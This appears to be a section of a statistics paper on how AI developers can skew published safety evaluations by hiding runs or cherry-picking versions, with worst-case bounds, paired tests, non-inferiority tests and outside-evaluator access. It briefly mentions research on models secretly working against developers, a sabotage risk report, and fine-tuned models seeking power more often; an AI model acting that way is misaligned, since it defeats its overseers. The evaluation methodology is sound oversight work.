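Crashes and refusals usually appear in the evaluator's logs, but a developer that tests its own model chooses which results to publish, so outsiders may not know that a run was withheld. The worst-case bounds also cover withheld runs, but only if the reader knows how many runs the developer planned.

Suppose two models each have a true violation rate of 20%. An outside evaluator gives the rival model 100 runs. The developer gives its own model 110, deletes ten violations and publishes the other 100. An ordinary test will find the developer's model significantly safer about 35% of the time. If the developer says it planned 110 runs, the bounds remove this error. The worst case counts the ten missing runs as violations, which is what they were, so the test gives the same result as it would on the complete data. But if the developer says it planned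 only 100, the range of W shrinks to a single number and the test is the ordinary one.

A reader who can't put an upper limit on the number of hidden runs can't use the bounds. Enough hidden runs could move any violation rate close to 100% if they were all violations, or close to 0% if they were all safe.

### A disclosed omission: GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the model a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI left out 23 of the problems and listed them all. Because SWE-bench Verified is a capability benchmark, where higher scores are better, the worst case for a model is that it would have failed the missing problems.

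If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score on the full benchmark would be 0.749 × 477/500, or about 71.5%. If it had solved them all, the score would be 4.6 points higher, about 76.1%. (No whole number of problems out of 477 gives 74.9%, so the published figure is probably an average over several runs.)

Two days before OpenAI published this score, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5% on all 500 problems. That is inside GPT-5's range, so the published scores don't show which model would solve more of the full set. GPT-5 would have to solve about 15 of the 23 omitted problems, or 66%, to match Claude Opus 4.1. It solved 75% of the others, so it would be slightly ahead if the omitted problems were no harder for it than the rest. But a lead of 0.4 points would mean little, because each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the problems are treated as a random sample.

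The omission matters less when OpenAI compares its own models, because it leaves out the same 23 problems for each. Its older model o3 scored 69.1%, and even if o3 had solved all 23 and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still lead by 0.9 points on the full benchmark. But the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 71.0%, and in the same worst case it would beat GPT-5 by 0.9 points.

OpenAI gives two reasons for the omission. A footnote says the 23 problems "could not run on our infrastructure", while a chart caption says their solutions "did not reliably pass". A problem that can't run for any model is like a failure before the agent starts, and dropping it is unlikely to favour any model. The caption is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't specify whose solutions it means. Leaving out problems that GPT-5 solved only some of the time would raise its score. Since the list is the same for every OpenAI model,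 the caption more likely refers to the benchmark's own reference solutions.

The research group Epoch AI also leaves out problems when it runs this benchmark, scoring 484 of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists typical causes, such as tests that need network access and conflicting software versions. In the worst case Epoch calculates, a model solves all 484 but would have failed the other 16, so its score is 3.2 points too high. Epoch expects a far smaller effect, because at least one model run elsewhere solved 11 of the 16. On a leaderboard that uses all 500 problems, leaving out the 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

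Epoch also notes that developers have used different sets of problems. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 problems but scored its later releases on all 500. A list of the omitted problems is more useful than their number alone, because anyone with access to the model can run it on those problems and narrow the range.

Researchers can disclose omissions from safety tests in the same way. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) collected 4,812 answers from ChatGPT's website and API on two benchmarks of bias and safety. They left refusals out of the accuracy figures but reported the refusal rate. A reader can use those two figures to calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy over all the answers.

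### How many hidden runs would overturn a result

When a developer doesn't disclose how many runs it made, a reader can calculate how many it would have to hide for its claim to fail. Suppose an outside evaluator finds 30 violations in 100 runs of a rival model, and the developer reports 12 in 100 for its own. The p-value for the difference is 0.002. If the developer hid h violations, its model had 12 + h violations in 100 + h runs.

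| Hidden violations | Developer's true violation rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 0.002 | Developer's model significantly safer |
| 7 | 17.8% | 0.039 | Developer's model significantly safer |
| 8 | 18.5% | 0.053 | No significant difference |
| 26 | 30.2% | 0.98 | Order reversed |
| 53 | 42.5% | 0.045 | Developer's model significantly more harmful |

The number needed to reverse the order has a simple formula. If the rival's violation rate is pA and the developer reports a rate of pB in m' runs, then h must exceed

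m'(pA − pB)/(1 − pA).

Here that is 100 × 0.18/0.70 = 25.7, so 26 hidden violations are enough.

These numbers are minimums, because they assume that every hidden run was a violation. If only half of the hidden runs were violations, it would take 22 hidden runs to remove the significance and more than 90 to reverse the order. If 30% or fewer were violations, no number of hidden runs could make the developer's model look worse than its rival.

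A larger published evaluation is harder to undermine. With 1,000 runs per model and the same violation rates, it would take 193 hidden violations to remove the significance, or 16% of all the developer's runs, compared with 7% in the smaller evaluation. Reversing the order would take about 20% in both cases, because that share depends only on the violation rates.

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed a similar count for reviews of published research: the number of unpublished studies with no effect that would make a combined result insignificant. Like a tipping point for known missing runs, the count for withheld runs is only a threshold, and readers have to judge whether the developer could have exceeded it. Eight extra runs of a short harmful prompt cost almost nothing, so expense is no reason to rule them out. Hiding 26 violations in agent tasks that each last several hours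 would cost more, and more employees would probably know about it.

### Choosing the best of several complete results

A developer can also mislead readers without removing any runs from the test it reports. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, all with a true violation rate of 20%. It runs each version 100 times and publishes only the lowest observed rate, which will be about 14% on average. If a rival model has the same true rate and is also run 100 times, a test will show the chosen version to be significantly safer about one time in seven. This error should occur only about one time in forty.

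The worst-case bounds don't help here because the chosen version completed all 100 planned runs, so no scores are missing. The reader needs to know how many other evaluations the developer is hiding. Knowing that there were nine, a reader could multiply the p-value by ten, which is the simplest correction for choosing among ten results. Alternatively, the developer could run the chosen version again and report only the new runs, since they played no part in the choice.

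The same problem arises when a developer chooses among tests, prompts or judges. For its SWE-bench score, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and says that the prompt did not help o3. On a test of following instructions over a long conversation, OpenAI replaced the default judge with one it found more accurate. Both choices may well be reasonable, and OpenAI disclosed them. However, readers can't tell from the chosen prompt how many others a developer tried.

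The best-documented case of choosing among versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test many private versions and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed the paper's conclusions and said that a developer who submits more versions for testing isn't treating other developers unfairly.

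That reply is about access to the ranking, and the statistical effect remains even if every developer may submit as many versions as it likes. The size of the effect depends on how many votes each private version received and whether the published score includes those votes. If the score uses only votes cast after the developer chose a version, the choice doesn't inflate the score. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so the case is evidence about how developers select results, not about harm.

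### Whether silence should count against a developer

A developer with good results has a reason to publish them, so readers may be able to infer bad results when a developer publishes nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. If buyers assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't reveal, nearly every seller does better by revealing it.

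For example, suppose developers' violation rates are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, and each developer knows its own rate and can prove it. If nobody publishes, readers expect a rate of 20% from everyone, so every developer below 20% gains by publishing. Readers then expect 30% from the developers that remain silent, so those between 20% and 30% publish as well. This continues until every developer has published except perhaps one at 40%, which gains nothing by publishing.

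The economist Ronald Dye objected in 1985 that the buyer may not know whether the seller has any information to reveal. Suppose one developer in four never ran the test and can't prove that it didn't. In the same example, developers now publish rates below 26.7% and hide higher ones. Half of the silent developers have no result, and their average rate is 20%. The other half are hiding a result, and their average rate is 33.3%. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect a rate of 26.7% from any silent developer, and a developer with a higher rate does better by staying silent. A third of the developers that have results hide them, even though the readers are perfectly rational.

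A reader who uses the worst-case bounds treats a missing run as Grossman and Milgrom's buyers treat silence, by assuming the worst. If the developer has stated how many runs it planned, it gains by publishing every safe run, because the reader would otherwise count that run as a violation. If the developer hasn't stated the number, Dye's objection applies, because the reader can't distinguish a hidden run from one that never took place.

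Both arguments assume that a developer can withhold a result but not falsify one. They also assume that readers notice when results are missing, but someone who sees only an average score in a product announcement probably won't.

### Registered plans and complete logs

A developer could fix the number of runs by registering its plan before the evaluation starts. The plan would state the exact version of each model, the items, the number of attempts at each item, the judge, the time and length limits, the stopping rule, and how the developer will treat runs without a score. Readers could then take n and m from the plan and count any planned run without a published score as missing.

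*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, and recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and keep the same model version throughout. It also found that organisations differ in how many attempts they allow, which makes their results hard to compare. A success rate means little without the number of attempts, because an attacker who has a hundred tries at a model will succeed more often than one who has a single try.

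Official guidance could make such reporting routine. According to Encarnación and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, released draft guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations of language models in January 2026. For the bounds to work, such guidelines would need to require the numbers of runs planned, started, completed and excluded for each model. A short reason for each exclusion would help readers decide whether a narrower range is justified.

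Registration can't stop a developer from running the whole evaluation in secret, changing the model or the settings until the results look good, and only then registering the plan. The registered runs would all be complete and honestly reported, but they would come from a model that the developer had chosen for this test. An outside organisation could limit this by keeping the test items secret until the official runs begin.

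A complete log would show what happened after registration. The software could number every run when it starts and give each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that deleting an entry would break the sequence. But a developer could keep a second log secret. When an outside group tests a model over the internet, the company that serves the model has its own record of the calls, which gives a second count. A developer that tests its own model on its own machines controls all the records, so somebody else has to be able to inspect them.

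### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator that runs its own tests knows how many runs it made. But most information about a model before its release comes from tests inside the company that built it. In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the six-member team's findings. Anthropic can require the team to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

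The first results under such a clause are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

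Readers learn from that table that the redacted evidence exists but not what it is, just as they can know the number of missing runs without knowing the scores. They can't calculate bounds for the redacted material, because it isn't a set of scores on a known scale. For an ordinary safety test, though, the same right would be enough. If METR could confirm that a developer made 110 runs and published 100, readers could calculate the worst case without seeing the other ten.

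METR (2026) had already done a similar check on Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers of the public version therefore don't have to rely on Anthropic alone to know what kind of material is missing.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ in ways that affect whether they could count runs:

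- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes access to records of the model's behaviour in training and in evaluations, but only for that training run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review selected alignment evaluations and a large number of past transcripts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it can ask for more access and that OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
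- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. In the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps to Apollo's last condition, because a confidential result can also be an unfavourable one.

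Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow. According to Von Arx, only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

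An assessor can count only the runs it can see, so these limits affect the count. Within a selected evaluation, Transluce could compare the transcripts with the published scores and find any missing runs. If OpenAI ran another evaluation and never mentioned it, Transluce might not know to ask about it. Transluce would be most likely to learn of such an evaluation from conversations with employees and internal messages. These sources would also help with the problem of choosing among versions, where every run in the published test is complete.

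Two of the assessors' rights partly answer Dye's objection. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. When an assessor reports that a developer refused to show it a set of results, readers know that those results exist and can be suspicious of the refusal. If the report also gives the number of runs in that set, readers can calculate the bounds.

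## What a rank comparison says about safety

If the range of W is narrow, the missing runs have little influence on the test. But even with no missing runs, the evaluator may not be able to answer their question with this test. Its p-value assumes independent runs, the test doesn't measure how much worse one run is than another, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equally safe.

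### Repeated and shared items

Evaluators often run each item several times and usually give both models the same items. Both practices affect the p-value, because the variance formula assumes independent runs, but they don't affect the bounds on W.

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 items five times on each model, and each model always responds the same way to the same item. Model A commits violations on 6 items and model B on 2. With no missing runs, A has 30 violations in 100 runs and B has 10, and the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.0004. But four of the five runs on each item only repeated the first. Counting each item once gives 6 violations in 20 for A and 2 in 20 for B, with a p-value of 0.12.

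Most models are less predictable. Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. If each item has k runs, then n runs carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With five runs on each of 20 items, that is 20 independent runs if ρ is 1, and 33 if ρ is 0.5. If two equally harmful models have unrelated weak spots, the ordinary test will find a false difference about 38% of the time when ρ is 1 and about 26% when it is 0.5. If the same items cause trouble for both models, that shared variation cancels out of the comparison, and the test may instead be too cautious.

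Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary between repeats. They tested three models in two agent frameworks, each at two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Each of the twelve configurations attempted the 500 coding problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times, making 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores still varied when the randomness was set to zero. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, but it then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the second run solved the problem.

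These figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. In one framework, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, the standard deviation would have been √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. The observed variance is about half what equal difficulty would give, so ρ is about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for another model, Devstral-2. At these values, five runs on each of 20 items give only as much information as 25 to 33 independent runs. ρ could be different for harmful requests than for coding problems.

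Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 repeats of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply when the agents are compared on the same 500 problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise due to drawing a new answer to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. Repeats reduce only the first kind. Even with unlimited repeats, an estimate of DeepSWE-preview's performance on similar problems would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

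The simplest remedy is to average each model's runs on each item and compare the averages. To test whether A is more harmful, the evaluator counts A's missing runs as safe and B's as violations before averaging. One missing run out of five can change the item's average by at most a fifth of the scale, whereas dropping the item would discard the four completed runs.

Since both models attempt the same items, a paired permutation test makes better use of the data:

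1. On each item, subtract B's average score from A's, and add up the differences.
2. Reverse the signs of the differences in every possible combination, because a positive difference is as likely as a negative one if the models are alike.
3. Take as the one-sided p-value the share of combinations whose total is at least as large as the original total.

Worst-case filling gives the exact upper limit for this p-value. Reversing the signs of a set of differences keeps the total at least as large only if that set adds up to zero or less. Lowering a difference can increase the number of sets that meet this condition but never reduce it, so the p-value is largest when every difference is as low as possible. That happens when all of A's missing runs are safe and all of B's are violations. The argument still holds if an evaluator uses only the order of the scores, replacing each difference with +1,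 0 or −1.

For pass/fail scores with one run per item, this is the exact McNemar test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses to compare proportions measured on the same items. Using this test can change the conclusion in the running example. Suppose A and B attempted the same 100 items, and A committed a violation on all ten items where B is known to have committed one. In the worst case, the rates are still 30% and 20%, but the two-sided p-value depends on which items B's missing runs were on.

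| Items with B's ten missing runs | Violation by A only | Violation by B only | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A was safe on all ten | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| A committed a violation on all ten | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |

If model B tends to crash on the items that make model A misbehave, the paired test can give a conclusive result when the unpaired test is inconclusive.

*Don't Drop the Singletons* (2026) proves that a related test for paired experiments keeps its error rate at any sample size when some members of pairs are missing. The proof requires that, given a unit's possible outcomes, its chance of going missing doesn't depend on which treatment it received. A filter that stops only one model's answers would break this condition, but worst-case filling doesn't need the condition. *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (2026) also uses the largest p-value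 consistent with the observed data, for comparisons that, like Lee's, cover only the units that would report under either treatment.

Evaluators who want a confidence interval can resample whole items, keeping all the runs on an item together. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this to test whether fine-tuning had made models less safe. Two of the three test sets had 30 questions, each in six wordings, and Kaplan treated the question rather than the wording as the independent unit. The software library *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole groups. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that this doesn't solve the problem of having very few groups. If runs are missing, the evaluator can fill in worst-case scores before resampling, so that the interval accounts for both the missing runs and the repeated runs on each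 item.

### Rare severe harm

An evaluator may care more about two catastrophic runs in 100 than about any number of runs with minor harm, but those two runs have little effect on the WMW test. Suppose A and B each complete 100 runs, each scored from 0 to 10, where 2 is minor harm and 10 is a catastrophe.

| Model | Runs scoring 0 | Runs scoring 2 | Runs scoring 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
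| A | 80 | 18 | 2 | 0.56 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.80 |

A's two catastrophic runs are each more harmful than every one of B's runs, which adds 200 to W. A's minor runs add 1,440 and its safe runs add 2,400, so W is 4,040, well below the 5,000 expected for equal models. The p-value is 0.003, so we would conclude from the test that B is more harmful. W would be the same if A's two worst runs had scored 3 instead of 10.

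The average also favours A here, but B would have the lower average if a catastrophe scored more than 22, which is eleven times the score for minor harm. Someone has to decide how many minor harms are as bad as one catastrophe, and the ranks don't contain that information.

Bounding W doesn't help either. If A's two catastrophic runs are the missing ones, W lies between 3,900 and 4,040, and every value in this range is significant. The evaluator can correctly report that A tends to be less harmful, whatever happened in the missing runs, without learning that both were catastrophic.

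A direct solution is to choose a threshold for severe harm before the evaluation and report the number of runs above it separately, with its own bounds. If none of a model's 100 completed runs is severe, the 95% upper limit on its severe-harm rate is 3.0%. If some of the 100 runs are missing, the worst-case limit counts them as severe, which raises it to 4.7% with one missing run and 10.2% with five.

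A small evaluation may also have too few runs to compare rates of severe runs. If model A has two severe runs in 100 and model B has none in 100, the p-value is 0.50. If both models have the same number of runs and B has no severe ones, A needs at least six severe runs for the difference to be significant. At a rate of 2%, that would take about 300 runs per model.

One of the other bounded tests by Zeng, Adams and Bodenham uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from how similar pairs of scores are. The similarity of scores x and y is e^(−β|x − y|), where β is a positive constant. It is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

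average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If the two distributions are identical, this is zero apart from chance variation. Any difference between them makes the true value positive.

Zeng and colleagues prove that when each run has one score, the part of the statistic that compares a missing score with the known ones is most extreme either when the missing score equals a known one or when it is infinitely far from all of them. The evaluator therefore needs to try only those values, and separately bounds the similarity between pairs of missing scores.

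In a simulation with 500 values per sample, one sample was missing only low values and the other only high ones. The bounded test's power fell sharply when more than 5% of values were missing if the samples differed by one standard deviation, and when more than 10% were missing if they differed by 1.5. *Two-sample Testing with Block-wise Missingness in Multi-source Data* (2025) evaluated the bounded test on data with 200 to 1,000 measurements per subject. The test was safe but very cautious, with no false differences in nine settings of 1,000 repetitions each, where a 5% level allows about 50 per setting.

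The MMD test is poor at detecting rare catastrophes. If two models differ only because 2% of one model's runs score 10 instead of 2, the true squared MMD is at most 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. With 100 runs per model, chance variation would usually be several times as large. A significant result shows that the distributions differ, but not which model is more harmful.

The bounded Ansari-Bradley test is a test for a difference in spread. It ranks all N scores together and adds up the distances of A's ranks from the middle rank, (N + 1)/2. With three runs per model, if A has ranks 1, 2 and 6, the distances from 3.5 are 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 6.5. The expected sum would be 4.5 if the models were alike, so A's scores are more spread out.

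The sum is smallest if A's missing runs fall in the middle and B's fall at the two ends. Zeng and colleagues find the lower bound by checking each way of dividing B's missing runs between the ends, and get the upper bound by swapping the two models. The R function abwm.test, documented on CRAN, carries out the test. An evaluator who also runs the bounded WMW test doubles the smaller of the two worst-case p-values.

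The method assumes that no two scores are equal, which rules out pass/fail results and most graded scales. It also assumes that the distributions differ only in location and spread. Because it uses ranks, changing a model's most harmful score from 3 to 10 has no effect. An unusually safe run adds as much to the spread as an unusually harmful one, so a wide spread alone isn't evidence of danger.

### Identical distributions and an even chance

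The usual null hypothesis of the WMW test is that the two models have the same distribution of scores. An evaluator who asks which model is more harmful may instead want to test whether each model is equally likely to be the worse one in a random pair of runs. The first hypothesis implies the second, but the second can also hold when the distributions differ.

For example, suppose B's scores are all close to 5, while half of A's are near 1 and half near 9. In a random pair, A is as likely to be better as worse, so W averages nm/2. W/nm will settle at 0.5 as the evaluator adds runs, even though A causes serious harm half the time and B never does.

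Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the test really examines the hypothesis of an even chance. He cites David van Dantzig's 1951 proof that, with enough data, the test detects any departure from an even chance and, if the significance level is strict enough, no other difference. In Grendár's simulation, two normal distributions had the same centre but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. With 1,000 values per sample, W/nm still averaged 0.50000 over 10,000 repetitions.

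Unequal spread also makes the standard variance wrong. In the extreme case, each of A's runs is either above or below all of B's, so W/nm is the share of A's runs that are above. If above and below are equally likely, this share has variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of A's runs. The test assumes a variance of about 1/(6n) when both models have n runs. The table shows how often the test would then declare one model more harmful, even though neither is more likely to score higher.

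| Runs of the model with the wide spread | Runs of the other model | False declarations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11% |
| 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 200 | 50 | 1% |

*Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (2026) also warns that the WMW test is especially unreliable when both the variances and the sample sizes differ. The Brunner-Munzel test is an alternative that estimates the variance of W/nm without assuming identical distributions. For each run of A, it finds the share of B's runs that score lower, and it does the same for each run of B. It then divides the variance of each model's shares by that model's number of runs and adds the two results.

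Statisticians differ on how to describe the original test. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) treats the even chance as the hypothesis and identical distributions as an extra assumption used to calculate the variance. *The robusTest package* (2022) concludes that the ordinary test is poorly calibrated without that assumption and offers a corrected version.

With missing runs, the Brunner-Munzel variance depends on unknown scores, but an evaluator can use an upper limit instead. The limit comes from pairing each run of the model with fewer runs with a different run of the other model. If the two models are equally likely to score higher, the result of each pair has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average over the pairs has a variance of at most 1/(4 × the smaller number of runs). W/nm is the mean of that average over all possible pairings, and averaging can't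 increase the variance, so the same limit applies to W/nm.

With 100 planned runs per model, the standard deviation of W is therefore at most 500, compared with the 409 used in the ordinary test. In the continuous example with fifteen missing runs, A would have to score higher in about 70% of the known pairs instead of 68%. This slightly higher threshold keeps the test valid in large samples whatever the two spreads are, as long as the runs are independent.

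For pass/fail scores, the two hypotheses are equivalent. If the chance is even, the two models have the same violation rate, so their score distributions are identical.

### Showing that a new model is no worse

Before replacing a model, a developer may want evidence that the new one is at least about as safe as the old one. A non-significant WMW test can't provide that evidence.

Kaplan reports how large a difference each comparison could have missed. On a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest change the method would detect 80% of the time was 11 to 23 percentage points. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, a Qwen model refused 79% of these requests, down from 87%. This 8-point drop could have been due to chance, but a real drop of that size could be important.

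A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the hypothesis that the new model is unacceptably worse and requires the data to rule that out. For pass/fail scores, the evaluator can account for missing runs as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, fix a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the violation rate.
2. Count the new model's missing runs as violations and the old model's as safe.
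3. Subtract the old model's violation rate from the new one's and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference.
4. Conclude that the new model is acceptably safe only if the upper limit of the interval is below the margin.

Only the upper limit matters, so this is a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. Suppose each model completes 990 of 1,000 planned runs and has 100 violations. In the worst case, all 10 of the new model's missing runs are violations and none of the old model's are, so the violation rates are 11% for the new model and 10% for the old one. The upper limit for the difference is 3.7 points, so the new model passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. If the evaluator dropped the missing runs, the upper limit would be 2.7 points and the new model would pass with either margin.

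If both models have the same violation rate among completed runs and lose the same share of runs, the worst-case difference equals that share, so the missing share must be below the margin. The table shows how many runs are needed for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin when both models have a 10% violation rate among completed runs.

| Missing from each model | Planned runs per model |
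|---|---|
| None | 570 |
| 2% | 1,700 |
| 4% | 16,000 |
| 5% or more | No number is enough |

The same method works for graded scales, with the margin set on W/nm. The evaluator gives the new model's missing runs the highest score and the old model's the lowest, computes W/nm, and adds 1.96 standard errors. This method doesn't assume the models are identical, so the variance limit of 1/(4 × the smaller number of runs) is the safer choice. With 1,000 runs per model, 1% missing from each, and each model more harmful in half of the known pairs, W/nm is at most 0.51 and the upper limit is 0.54. The evaluator could then conclude that the new model is more harmful in less than 55% of pairs.

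Pairing can greatly reduce the number of items such tests need. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. When two models disagree on 12% of items, the median in public records, Singh calculates that 1,855 shared items are needed to show that their accuracies are within 2 points of each other, compared with 7,722 if the runs are treated as independent. But the formula is for a one-sided non-inferiority test with 80% power. Showing that neither model is more than 2 points worse, with the same power, would take about 2,570 shared items.

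Two models with similar total scores can still differ on many individual items. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Two models with equal violation rates could likewise misbehave on different requests, and the new model's violations could be more dangerous.

The choice of margin is partly a judgement about acceptable harm. A 5-point margin allows up to 50,000 extra violations per million harmful requests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement rather than a round number, and setting it before seeing the data. None of the 16 claims Singh audited stated a margin in advance. Developers should also compare each new model with the same earlier model, because if each release may be 5 points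 worse than the one before, four releases could raise the violation rate by 20 points.

A non-inferiority result applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models could reason before answering, the one trained on mostly harmful advice declined to seek extra resources or power 1.2 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4 points more. This result would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the same model declined 30 points less often.
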